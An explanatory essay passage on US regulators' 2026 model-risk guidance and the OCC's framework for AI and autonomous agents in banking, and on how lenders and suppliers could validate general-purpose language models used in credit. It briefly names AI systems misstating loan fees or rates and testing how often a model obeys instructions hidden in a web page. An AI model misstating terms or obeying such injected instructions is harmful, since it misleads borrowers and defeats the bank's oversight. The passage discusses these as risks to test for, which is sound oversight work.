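US bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, recommends that development begin with a clear statement of purpose. Validation then covers whether the design is sound, how the outputs compare with real outcomes, and whether the model still performs well as customers and markets change. Banks should apply this to models they buy too, even if the supplier won't reveal the code. The guidance also notes that an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it, which describes lender B fairly well.

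The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticise a bank just for not following it, but they may still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which a bank could take to mean its own losses and so pay little attention to the 495 reliable applicants. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software, so it wouldn't cover an accounts program that changed 6.9 to 8.9 per cent.

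The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled this gap in November with a framework for its examiners. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, according to the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a supplier can change the model. Examiners may also ask whether human reviewers have the information, authority and practical ability to step in.

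The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) adds two details relevant to the disputed loan: the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in its highest risk tier, and it specifically mentions AI systems that misstate fees or rates. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. US banks therefore have fairly good advice on validation but few rules requiring them to follow it.

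### Models with no single use

Validation assumes that somebody can say what the system is for. A general-purpose language model can write code, summarise a contract or compare loans, so its developer has no single intended use to validate it against. Tests such as SWE-bench Verified instead measure a broad ability, in this case coding, and even a sound coding test would give little evidence of whether the model can read a table of loan terms.

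The usual reply is that each deployment has a use even if the model doesn't. The lender may run the same model in a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and in a system that sets rates, and it can validate each system for its own purpose. Steptoe explains that the OCC similarly bases its tiers on what a system does and is allowed to do, so giving an agent more authority can change its risk even if the model stays the same.

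This seems right for the lender, which decides what its systems do. But it leaves the lender with a lot of work and limited means to do it, because the supplier holds the weights and may update the model without saying so. It makes more sense for the supplier to run some of the tests, such as checking how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a web page, since every customer would otherwise have to repeat them. The lender would still need its own tests, because that rate can change with the tools and instructions the lender adds.

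The reply is weaker for the applicant's assistant. She might ask it for a roof loan on Monday and a birthday present on Tuesday, and its operator can't validate every errand in advance. The operator could validate the few that can do serious damage, such as borrowing, and rely on her approval for the rest. But it would have to decide which errands are serious, and a customer may well think of one that isn't on its list.
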